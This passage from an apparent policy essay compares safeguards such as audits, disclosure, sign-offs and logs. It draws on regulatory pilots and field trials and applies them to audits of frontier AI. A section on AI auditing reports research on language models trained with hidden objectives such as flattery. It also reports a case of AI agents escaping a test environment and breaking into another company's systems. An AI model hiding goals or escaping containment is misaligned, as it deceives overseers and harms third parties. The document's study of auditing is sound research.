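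The pilot included thousands of stocks trading every day, so it could detect a change of a fifth of a cent and did not have the psychotherapy trials' problem of small samples. Its results on prices were still disputed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uptick Rule* (2010), researchers at the New England Complex Systems Institute complained that the SEC had dismissed as insignificant a finding that exempt stocks returned 2% less. Black and colleagues later used a longer period and a sample closer to the full experiment, and found no difference in returns before, during or after the pilot. Their evidence is stronger, partly because it includes the period after the SEC had lifted the rule for the control stocks too.

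### Sixty effects of a weak rule

Black and colleagues count more than 60 papers that attribute indirect effects to the pilot. These papers claim that managers of exempt companies cut investment and research, managed their earnings less, changed their pay plans and spent less on workplace safety, and that auditors charged these companies more.

These would be remarkable effects for a rule that delayed some trades by a few minutes, so Black and colleagues checked whether its suspension had first changed short selling and prices. If the rule had seriously held back pessimistic investors, suspending it should have increased the number of shares sold short and lowered prices, but it did neither. Managers might still have acted out of fear, so they also searched the business press and every comment letter to the SEC, and found no opposition from managers. By contrast, a 1993 proposal to make companies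 count employee stock options as an expense had caused an outcry. They accept that the lack of opposition doesn't rule out fear.

Any gap that the pilot had opened between the two groups should have closed when the SEC lifted the rule for everyone. Black and colleagues found that few of the 60 papers tested for this reversal, and those that did often found none. They then reran the main analyses of four papers from leading journals with one common method and found minimal support for the reported effects. *The Road to False Positives*, a follow-up by Black, Desai and colleagues, concludes that researchers keep wide discretion over samples and statistical models even when the experiment is truly randomized.

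Random assignment prevents errors caused by groups that differ from the start, but not errors caused by researchers choosing among many outcomes and several ways to define the sample. If a rule affects none of 100 outcomes and researchers test each at the usual 5% level, about five will look significant. A regulator planning a pilot should therefore name beforehand the main outcome and the intermediate steps that would have to change if the effect is real.

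### Lifting the rule for everyone

The SEC repealed the rule for all stocks on July 6, 2007. *Potential pilot problems* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2019) used records of every short-sale order on the New York Stock Exchange and found that trading changed both in the 2,000 stocks that still had the rule and in the pilot stocks, which were already exempt. If the pilot had measured everything that mattered, the repeal should have changed trading only in the first group.

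They measured how aggressively short sellers traded. A patient seller waits for a buyer to pay the asking price and earns a small premium over the midpoint between the buying and selling quotes, while an impatient seller accepts less. The table shows the average premium in basis points (hundredths of a percent) in the 20 trading days before and after each event.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
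| 2005, rule suspended | 4.11 | 2.18 | −1.94 |
| 2005, rule kept | 4.29 | 5.87 | +1.58 |
| 2007, rule lifted | 5.92 | 2.11 | −3.82 |
| 2007, already exempt | 3.07 | 1.97 | −1.11 |

The standard way to analyze a pilot is to subtract the change in the control group from the change in the treated group. For 2005 this gives −3.52, almost twice the actual change in the exempt stocks, because short sellers became more patient in the stocks that kept the rule. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that aggressive traders had moved to the exempt stocks. For 2007 the same subtraction gives −2.71, which understates the change by 29%, because short sellers also became more aggressive in stocks whose legal rules had not changed.

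In general, let Y(lifted, p) be the average outcome for stocks without the rule when a share p of all stocks are exempt, and Y(kept, p) the average for stocks that still have it. The effect of exempting a share p then splits into two parts:

Y(lifted, p) − Y(kept, 0) = [Y(lifted, p) − Y(kept, p)] + [Y(kept, p) − Y(kept, 0)]

Comparing a pilot's exempt stocks with its control group measures the first bracket. The second bracket is the spillover onto stocks that keep the rule, which the usual analysis assumes is zero. A regulator considering full repeal needs to know the left-hand side at p = 1, but a pilot that exempts a third of the market can't measure that if the effect depends on p.

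Boehmer and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why it did. Some traders short a whole list of stocks at once. For example, when contracts on a stock index are cheap compared with the shares in it, a trader can buy the contracts and short every share in the index for a small, nearly certain profit. This works only if all the sales go through immediately. While two-thirds of the stocks still had the rule, the trader would have been left with partly completed trades. The exemptions were complementary in the same sense as an audit and its log, except that they applied to different stocks rather than different components. As expected under this explanation, short selling in the two groups moved together more closely after the full repeal and less closely after the partial one.

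By a second measure, the pilot's method would have missed nearly all of the effect. The share of short-sale orders priced for immediate execution rose by 4.4 percentage points in the stocks that lost the rule in 2007 and by 4.0 points in those already exempt. The difference of 0.4 points is not statistically significant.

The evidence for spillovers is weaker than the evidence from the pilot itself because it compares the same stocks before and after the repeal, so anything else that changed in July 2007 could have contributed. Between the 2005 and 2007 events, with no change in the rule, the premium in exempt stocks rose from 2.18 to 3.07 basis points, nearly as large a shift as the 2007 spillover. The 2007 change, however, came on the day of the repeal. When Boehmer and colleagues adjusted for market conditions, the spillover fell from 1.11 to 0.81 basis points, and it was no longer significant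 in one of two further checks. For the overall gap between buying and selling prices, the spillover disappeared after the adjustment.

Spillovers are easier to measure across many separate markets, because a regulator can exempt a tenth of the firms in some and half in others. Finance usually has only one market. Boehmer and colleagues still recommend pilots, but want planners to consider in advance how the control group might react.

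### A test in calm weather

Before the repeal, New York Stock Exchange officials warned that the market had not fallen rapidly and steeply during the pilot. They asked for the power to reinstate the rule if it did, and the SEC refused. Within weeks of the repeal, markets became turbulent, and in 2008 they crashed.

Many investors and several members of Congress blamed the repeal. In *Unshackling Short Sellers*, Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2008) found no evidence that it contributed to the volatility of late July and early August 2007. But by then no stock had the rule, so nobody could compare stocks with and without it. If the SEC had left the pilot running until the end of 2008, it would have had a nearly random comparison of 1,000 exempt stocks with 2,000 restricted ones through the worst crash in decades.

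In September 2008 the SEC banned most short sales in nearly 1,000 financial stocks for about three weeks. *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2009) found that short selling in the larger of these stocks fell by about 77%. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of an early version of the study, banned and unbanned stocks both then fell sharply, and trading conditions became much worse in the banned ones. The ban was a poor experiment, however. The SEC chose those stocks because they were in trouble, so they were bound to differ from the rest. A total ban is also much stricter than a rule about prices, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the milder rule would have helped.

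In February 2010 the SEC voted 3–2 for a new restriction. Under its *Amendments to Regulation SHO* (2010), once a stock drops 10% below its previous closing price, short sellers can sell it only above the best current offer to buy for the rest of that day and the next, so ordinary owners get to sell first. The restriction does not apply in normal conditions, where the pilot had found little use for the old rule.

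The SEC wrote that no later study had given it reason to doubt the pilot's results, and that it knew of no empirical evidence that the repeal had increased volatility. But it was worried about conditions that had rarely occurred during the pilot. By the SEC's calculation, the new limit would have applied to about 1.3% of stocks on an average day from 2004 to 2006, and to about 4% over a longer period that included the crisis.

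The pilot's data were more relevant than this suggests. If the 1.3% rate also held for the Russell 3000, about 13 exempt stocks and 26 restricted ones fell that far on an average day, which adds up to thousands of cases over the two years. Researchers could use these cases to study short selling in a single falling stock, provided that the exemption itself hadn't changed which stocks fell, but not to study a panic in which hundreds of stocks fall together.

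Many people urged the SEC to try the new limit on some stocks first. It declined for two reasons. The 2005 pilot had only switched off an existing rule, but the new limit would require trading firms to build systems, which would cost the same whether the limit covered some stocks or all. The SEC also wanted to restore investors' confidence and thought a temporary measure would not do so.

The second reason was convenient for the SEC, but it does identify a limit of partial tests. If investors' trust depends on how they see the market as a whole, it will be the same for exempt and restricted stocks, and comparing them will show no effect even if the rule matters a great deal. Surveys before and after would be the obvious alternative, but the ones the SEC had gave conflicting results.

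### Three requirements in nested groups

The SEC's Tick Size Pilot, which ran from October 2016 to September 2018, added requirements instead of lifting one. It aimed to improve trading in the stocks of smaller companies, and Boehmer and colleagues describe its design. About 1,200 stocks went into three test groups, with about 1,400 more as controls:

- In the first group, traders had to quote prices in steps of five cents.
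- The second group had the same quoting rule plus restrictions on the prices at which trades could take place.
- The third group had both of these plus a "trade-at" rule, under which anyone filling an order away from an exchange had to offer a significantly better price or size.

The pilot tested four of the eight possible combinations. Comparing the first group with the controls gives the add-one-in value of the quoting rule. Comparing the second group with the first shows what the trading restrictions add to the quoting rule alone. Comparing the third group with the second gives the leave-one-out value of the trade-at rule.

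The design can't show what the trade-at rule would do without the other two requirements, or what the full package would lose if the SEC dropped only the quoting rule. It also can't measure interactions between requirements, since no two of them appear in all four combinations. The pilot added the requirements in only one order, which is a reasonable way to save on test groups if the SEC would never adopt them in any other order. If the SEC might want the trade-at rule without the quoting rule, it would need a test group that the pilot didn't include.

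Boehmer and colleagues thought trading in whole lists of stocks would matter less here than in 2005, but that investors might move between groups or leave small stocks altogether. Because there were several test groups, such movement could distort every comparison at once.

### The court that stopped an experiment

In December 2018 the SEC adopted the Transaction Fee Pilot. Exchanges charge brokers for some orders and pay them rebates for others, and the SEC wanted to know whether this influences where brokers send their customers' orders. The pilot would have lowered the cap on fees for one group of stocks and banned rebates for another. The large exchange companies sued.

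In *New York Stock Exchange v. SEC* (2020), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the pilot before any of its limits took effect. The court held that Congress had not given the SEC the power to impose costly and unequal requirements merely to find out whether a problem needed regulating.

This and the SEC's argument about costs make it easier to test an old rule by lifting it than to test a new one by imposing it on a few, so regulators will tend to learn more about the rules they already have than about new ones. But the decision interprets the SEC's own statute, so a legislature that wants a regulator to run experiments can write that power into the law.

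### Removing an audit without a lottery

Exemptions from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 more closely resemble the example of the developer with an audit, a sign-off and a disclosure. Congress passed the act after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. Section 404(a) requires managers to report on whether their company's financial controls work, and senior executives must separately certify its accounts. Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on the controls.

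Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands never had to obtain this opinion, because the SEC kept postponing the duty and Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. In 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted many companies with annual revenue below $100 million. The exemption removes only the audit of the controls. Exempt companies generally still publish the managers' report, their executives still certify the accounts, and an auditor still examines the accounts.

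The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that exempt companies had generally corrected their published accounts at a higher rate than other companies. This is consistent with the audit preventing errors, but exempt companies are also smaller and often younger, have fewer accountants, and might make more mistakes under any rule. Some companies also choose which group they are in. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found signs that companies held down their size to stay exempt.

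Counting the weaknesses that companies disclose would be even more misleading, because auditors help find them. In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) therefore looked for exempt companies that reported sound controls but probably had weak ones. They estimated that failing to fix the weaknesses reduced these companies' later earnings by more than the exemption saved in audit fees. The estimate depends on their model of which companies had hidden weaknesses, since nobody had audited the controls.

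Comparing companies just above and just below the $75 million line reduces the differences in size. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, did this for the first years of the law and found that companies above the line paid much higher audit fees and reported their earnings more cautiously. But companies above the line then had to provide both the managers' report and the auditor's opinion, while those below it had to provide neither, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the two duties. To isolate the effect of the auditor's opinion, the SEC would need to randomly exempt some companies near a threshold from that requirement and keep the managers' report for all of them.

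## What do field trials show about audits, disclosure, sign-offs and logs?

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat agreed to assign plants to audit rules by lottery, which the SEC did not do when it exempted companies from an audit of their financial controls. All the plants in the trial still had to be audited. For two years, half of them had auditors who worked under new rules, while the other half kept the old system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

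### Who pays the auditor

The old system had strict rules. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, no audit firm could visit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose the right to audit. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

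The researchers checked the auditors' reports by sending engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulate matter, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

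The reform had four parts:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees;
- engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning;
- in the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on the auditor's accuracy.

Among the 473 plants, the reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants under the new rules also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. Most of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, because a few control plants had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to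 think the extreme readings were genuine.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed group than at one in the other group. The reform therefore changed how firms reported, in addition to any effect it had in attracting honest auditors. Illinois will forbid frontier developers to pay auditors a fee that depends on the result, but the developer will still choose the auditor. The auditor may therefore have a reason to be lenient, as the Gujarat auditors did, in the hope of being hired again.

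The trial shows that the package worked, but not which parts were necessary. Duflo and colleagues consider the parts complementary. Higher pay without re-checks would leave auditors free to take money from the plant too. Re-checks without random assignment would still let lenient auditors win business, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the work. These arguments are plausible, but the trial tested only two of the sixteen possible combinations. Dividing its 473 plants among all sixteen would have left about 30 in each. A third group with everything except the re-checks could have shown how much they added to the other parts, though less precisely than the trial measured the effect of the whole package.

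When the bonus began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, after allowing for the trend in each group. This suggests that the bonus affected their reports. But the researchers had also shown auditors how the bonus formula scored their first-year readings, and they reallocated auditors at the start of each year, so either step could explain some of the increase.

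In January 2015 the regulator changed its rules. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial, auditors would be assigned at random and have their work double-checked. 3ie's summary does not mention central payment or bonuses. If the regulator left those out, it adopted a combination that the trial had not tested and that Duflo and colleagues' reasoning suggests would be weaker.

### Two checks on the same road

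*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested two checks in combination across 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with public money. Some villages learned before construction that government auditors would definitely examine the project, while in the others the chance was about 4%. Independently of the audits, some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money. Some invitations included an anonymous comment form.

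Olken measured theft by comparing each road's estimated cost with the village's accounts. To estimate the cost, engineers dug holes in the finished roads to see how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken used four test roads to estimate how much material is normally lost without theft.

The promise of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28% of the total. Invitations and comment forms made little difference on average. Auditors had not yet visited most of the villages when the engineers measured their roads, and Olken found no significant difference between audited and unaudited villages, so most of the reduction came from the threat of an audit.

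The auditors didn't examine who got jobs on the project. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to work on it. The average for all households was 30%. Officials may have replaced theft with favors to their families, although they may also have hired people they trusted to do good work. Olken's evidence suggests favors but isn't conclusive. Either way, measuring only missing money may overstate what the audits achieved.

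Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the data in a paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption* to test whether the two checks interact. They focused on villages where schoolchildren took the invitations home, because village heads could steer the other invitations to their supporters. The table shows the average share of spending that was missing.

| | No audit | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
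| Invitations through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

In villages with both checks, removing the audit alone raises missing spending by 1.1 points and removing the invitations alone lowers it by 0.9, so a leave-one-out test would suggest that neither check matters. But removing both raises missing spending by about ten points. The interaction on the difference scale is −10 points, so the two checks are clearly redundant with each other.

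The two checks also overlap more than they would if each removed its usual share of theft regardless of the other, which would have left about 13% of spending missing instead of 20%. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the difference to the villagers' behavior. Invitations led people to raise more problems at the meetings and made serious action, such as replacing a supplier, more likely, but only where there was no audit. Villagers may have thought that their efforts would add nothing to the auditors'.

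This is some of the best field evidence that two safeguards can each make the other look less valuable than it is, but it comes from a subgroup that the researchers chose after Olken had published the main results. Invitations handed out by neighborhood heads had little effect with or without an audit. Olken randomly assigned how invitations were distributed, so the comparison is still fair, but the result needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

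Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that invitations alone are almost three times as cost-effective as audits alone. This estimate applies to a government that has neither check and can afford to add only one. A government that already has both would save much more by dropping the audits than by dropping the invitations, but it would then depend entirely on villagers who may have grown used to leaving the work to auditors.

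### What an auditor of an AI model needs

In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues tested what auditors of an AI model can find with different kinds of access. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and they could examine the model's internal parameters and training data as well as question it. The team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers.

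The result is suggestive, but only one team had restricted access. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be this one. The restriction also removed both the parameters and the training data, so the result can't show which of them the team needed.

Researchers can run many more audits when AI agents replace human teams. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. The researchers gave the agent a basic chat interface, then added one tool at a time and ran 16 attempts per model for each tool.

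The agent found the behavior in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. Adding a tool that made the model continue raw text, outside the usual chat format, made no real difference. Success rose to 58.0% when a second AI model wrote a varied set of texts for the tool, although both versions gave the agent the same access to the model. The agent never used the simpler version in two-thirds of the attempts where it was available.

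Some tools made the audits worse. One altered the model's internal workings to make it more honest, but success fell to 22.3% because the altered model often reported faults it didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them. On the models hardest to audit, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than about two percentage points.

These tests added one tool at a time, so they don't show how the tools would work in combination. The models also acquired their behaviors through narrow extra training, which may make them easier to audit than a model whose faults emerged by accident. Still, the results show that a regulation giving auditors more access may achieve nothing if they lack the time or skill to use it.

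Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied three of the auditor's resources together: access to the model's internals, the number of questions the auditor can ask, and computing power. They trained small neural networks as auditors for three tasks: estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, catching a developer who answers the auditor's question with the model's response to a different question, and telling when a language model is lying.

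More questions and computing power helped most with the first task, and access to the model's internal layers helped most with the second. For detecting lies, seeing one internal layer was crucial, but seeing more added little. Some resources could partly replace others, so a developer unwilling to give access to its model's internals might offer the auditor more questions instead. Goyal and colleagues could look for such substitutes directly because they tested combinations of resources, which AuditBench could not do. Their results describe what trained networks can do when the researchers already know the right answers, and a human auditor of a frontier model may need a different mix of resources.

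*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside auditors can often only query a model, and only if the developer agrees. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which access was even narrower. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

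### Publishing what an inspector finds

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. More generally, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they are concerned about trade secrets. It is therefore important to know how much of an audit's effect comes from publication.

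In Indonesia, auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so the threat of embarrassment probably mattered more than the threat of court. Olken estimated that audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years, cutting missing spending to about 6%. But every audited village had a public reading, so we can't tell from this trial what a confidential audit would have done.

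The best evidence on publication itself comes from workplace safety in the United States. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began to issue press releases about employers that received large fines. Fines just above a cutoff usually led to a press release, while those just below it usually didn't. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares employers on either side of that cutoff. They should otherwise be similar, so later differences between them can be attributed to the publicity.

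After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, other workplaces in the same area and industry complied better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed about 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The evidence suggested that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from their own workers.

The estimate for OSHA's press releases holds while inspections continue, because each release reports what an inspector found. Without inspections, there would soon be nothing to publish and employers would have no reason to fear the next release, so press releases could not replace inspections. Publication complements inspection as a log complements an audit, and removing inspections in a leave-one-out test would therefore remove the benefits of both.

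Frontier developers write the frameworks and reports they must publish, unlike OSHA's press releases, which the agency writes. OSHA's experience is more relevant to the published summary of an Illinois audit, provided that the auditor can include findings the developer doesn't welcome and that customers, employees or officials respond to them.

### Signatures and checklists

The Indonesian road projects also had a sign-off. Officials got the money in three installments, and received the second and third only after a village meeting had approved their accounts. Even so, about a quarter of spending went missing on average. Only 30 to 50 people usually attended the meetings, most of them from the village elite, and the village head, an ally of the officials, normally decided whom to invite.

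Olken's invitations changed who attended this sign-off and raised attendance by about 40%. When invitations came with comment forms, which changed what attendees knew, and someone read out a summary, the chance of serious action at a meeting rose by 1.5 percentage points. That is a large proportional increase, but meetings took such action only about 3% of the time. The trial never removed the approval step, so it compares a fuller version with a weak one and doesn't measure the effect of the weak version itself.

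The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a more demanding kind of sign-off. The team must stop at three points, for example before the first cut to confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and compared results before and after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications fell by more than a third.

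Ontario then made its hospitals adopt a checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after adoption, and found that the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time.

Several things could explain the gap between the two studies. The hospitals in the first study volunteered and had help from the research team, and some started with much higher death rates. Ontario's hospitals had to adopt the checklist, and staff could tick the boxes without having the conversation. Neither study assigned hospitals at random, so other changes could have contributed to either result. Ontario's data are also compatible with a reduction in deaths of up to about a fifth, so they are weak evidence that the checklist is useless. However, they are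 good evidence that ordering hospitals to use one does not reliably reproduce the first study's results.

A 2012 study seemed to show that people fill in a form more honestly if they sign it at the top beforehand than at the bottom afterwards. Companies and governments liked this idea because moving a signature costs almost nothing. The original researchers and others (Kristal et al., 2020) found no such effect in six further experiments. The journal retracted the 2012 study in 2021 after other researchers found strong signs that someone had fabricated the data in its field experiment.

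The failed replications settle a question about where to put a signature. They don't show that signatures are worthless, since both groups signed.

### Records and their readers

In Washington, DC, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) randomly assigned body cameras to about half of more than 2,000 police officers and found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints from the public. Many police departments had hoped that cameras would make officers behave better, as well as provide evidence when someone complained.

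Officers with and without cameras often attended the same incidents, so colleagues' cameras recorded some of the control group, which would shrink any difference between the groups. A camera is also unlikely to change an officer's conduct unless the officer expects supervisors, prosecutors or courts to watch the footage and act on it. The researchers also found no clear effect on court outcomes. They did not measure how often investigators could establish what happened in a disputed incident.

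In the Indonesian road projects, government auditors found that half of the villages had not kept the daily expense ledger properly, and 17% lacked receipts for some spending. Villages with better paperwork had less money missing, on average 5.5 percentage points less for each standard deviation of improvement in the auditors' administrative score. But the trial did not vary the quality of record-keeping, so honest villages may have kept better books. A missing receipt also does not prove theft, and Olken suggests that this is one reason why a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain.

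A log of changes to an AI model would have the same problem. If a safety team could disable a safeguard without leaving an entry, a gap in the log would raise suspicion without identifying anyone. The log would help an auditor more if the software wrote entries automatically and staff couldn't edit them, though someone would still have to read it.

### Requirements that exist only on paper

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites of 391 employers and found audit summaries from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law lets employers decide for themselves whether a tool plays a large enough role in hiring to be covered.

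If the city repealed the requirement and compared hiring before and after, it would probably find no difference, even if audits halved discrimination wherever they took place. If the 391 employers are typical, fewer than one in twenty would have an audit to lose, so repeal would raise average discrimination by only about 2% of the level without audits. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting this one would take several hundred times as many employers as if every employer had an audit. A lobbyist could present the finding of no difference as proof that bias audits don't work.

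The failure of Gujarat's old audits was less obvious. About 70% of the plants filed a report each year, so a count of reports would have suggested that the system was working fairly well. Only the engineers' measurements showed how many of the readings were false. The regulator already trusted the reports so little that its review was mostly a formality. Abolishing these audits would probably have changed pollution very little, but the reformed audits, which had the same name and covered the same pollutants, reduced it.

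Before removing a requirement to see whether it matters, a tester should check a sample of cases for how often and how well people follow it. If they rarely follow it, the more useful trial is to enforce it for a randomly chosen group and compare that group with the rest.

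## Can past incidents show which safeguard would have made the difference?

Trials like those in Gujarat and Indonesia need hundreds of plants or villages. After a serious accident, investigators usually have a single case and can't wait for enough others to form a sample. Instead they imagine adding or removing a safeguard and judge whether the harm would still have happened. This can identify missing safeguards that would probably have helped, but it is a poor way to judge how much the existing safeguards matter.

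### Changing one step of an accident

In this analysis, investigators reconstruct the sequence of events, list the barriers that could have interrupted it, change one barrier, and judge whether the harm would still have happened. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter in a handbook on incident investigation, uses the example of a fire on the cargo ship Nanticoke in July 1999.

Investigators reconstruct the sequence by recording an actor, an action and a time for each event. On the ship Nanticoke, for example, an engineer cleaned a fuel filter on one of the generators and tested it for leaks at about 15:00. The chief engineer inspected the generators at 15:15 and found nothing wrong. A fire drill then began, and the chief engineer kept watch from a control room with no view of the generator. Shortly after the drill ended at 16:00, a temperature alarm went off and the engine room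 was full of smoke. Fuel had sprayed from the filter and caught fire on a hot part of the generator.

In the second step, called barrier analysis, investigators ask whether each barrier existed, whether anyone used it and whether it worked. An earlier modification to the filter had removed a groove that helped its copper gasket seal. There was no spare gasket on board, so the engineer had reused the old one. The leak test and the inspection both took place, but neither prevented the fire.

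For the last two steps, investigators use the but-for test, which *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) describes as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. An act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened but for the act. The leak clearly meets this test, because without fuel there would have been no fire. The missing cover on an exhaust pipe is harder to judge, because investigators could not establish whether the fuel caught fire there or on a nearby metal tap. If it was the tap, covering the exhaust would not have prevented the fire. If both were hot enough to light the spray, covering only one might not have prevented it.

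The but-for test is a leave-one-out test on a single case, and investigators have to supply one of the two results themselves.

### Four other versions of a gas explosion

Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez-Droguett and Groth (2022), in *A novel probabilistic approach to counterfactual reasoning in system safety*, replace the yes-or-no judgment with a probability. Their case is a gas explosion in Sun Prairie, Wisconsin, in July 2018, which killed one person and injured eight. A contractor laying cables had hit a gas pipe. State law required the contractor to notify a call center before digging, so that someone could mark the pipes. The contractor had instead relied on marks made the month before for another company. Two federal agencies blamed the missing notification. The contractor replied that the old marks were wrong, which nobody could confirm or refute.

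The researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. First they entered the known facts, including that the pipe was hit, to update the probabilities of the background conditions. Then they changed one fact, for example by supposing that the contractor had given notice, and recalculated the risk of hitting the pipe.

| Version of events | Risk of hitting the pipe |
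|---|---|
| As it happened, calculated without using the fact of the hit | 25.75% |
| Contractor gives notice | 10.39% |
| Old marks are wrong, no notice | 68.03% |
| Old marks are wrong, contractor gives notice | 11.85% |
| Old marks are wrong, no notice, contractor digs carefully | 60.75% |

The results support the agencies' conclusion, but the agencies missed that careful digging would have lowered the risk by only about seven percentage points if the marks were wrong. Excavators often fail to give notice, so Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues conclude that the industry needs another barrier for those cases.

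If giving notice never causes a hit, the chance that it would have prevented this accident is roughly 60%, which is the proportional fall in risk from 25.75% to 10.39%. The 10.39% does not imply a 90% chance of prevention, because even a rerun with nothing changed could easily end without a hit. The model carries the background conditions over into the alternative version but redraws the remaining random factors. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues advise comparing the versions with each other instead of relying on any one figure.

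The answers also depend on the model, and nobody can check them because the accident happened only once. Gas pipe damage is common enough in the United States for researchers to estimate the links from data, but they cannot yet do this for dangerous AI releases.

### When either of two safeguards would have been enough

Suppose a developer releases a dangerous model without an audit or a sign-off, either of which would have caught the danger. Both safeguards pass the but-for test, since adding either would have prevented the harm. An inquiry might then recommend both, although in this case the second would have added nothing to the first. An inquiry that looked only at audits would recommend an audit just as confidently.

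If the developer has both checks and either alone would catch the model, the but-for test credits neither, just as leave-one-out gives no value to either of two fully redundant checks.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a fix. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) explains it with a forest fire. Lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest, so neither passes the but-for test. But without the lightning, the fire would depend on the match, so the match counts as a cause, and the same argument applies to the lightning. Roughly, A is a cause of B if B depends on A once certain other facts have been changed, though further conditions limit which facts may be changed. By this definition, the audit and the sign-off both helped to stop the release.

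Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the repair into a number. The degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other facts that have to change before the outcome depends on the cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so N is 0 and each of the six voters has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

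| What happened | Passes the but-for test | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks were missing and the model got out | Each absence | 1 for each absence |
| Both checks would have caught the model, and it was stopped | Neither check | 1/2 for each check |
| Only the audit would have caught the model, and it was stopped | The audit | 1 for the audit, 0 for the sign-off |

These numbers can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a total. Each of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election has a responsibility of 1, which makes their combined responsibility 6. Components that contribute unequally can also get the same number. If the audit works only with the log, and the sign-off would have stopped the model without either, all three components get 1/2. Shapley values would give the sign-off two-thirds of the credit and the audit and log one-sixth each, because the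 sign-off works alone.

Responsibility also depends on the order of events. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Suzy's responsibility for breaking the bottle is 1/2 and Billy's is 0, although his rock would have broken it a moment later. By the same reasoning, if the auditor stops a release before the file reaches the executive, the executive's sign-off gets no credit. That is a sensible way to decide who stopped the release, but it would be a bad reason to drop the sign-off.

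Halpern stresses that each verdict holds only within a particular model of the events, and that two similar models can give different verdicts. He counts this as an advantage because people can then argue about which model is better. The definition is also open to dispute. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) compares three versions, which all count every but-for cause as a cause but give different answers in some other cases. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes a case in which the theory gives the same answer as the but-for test and has the same problem. The repair helps investigators mainly by stopping them from dismissing a safeguard because a second one would have worked too.

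### Hindsight and missing successes

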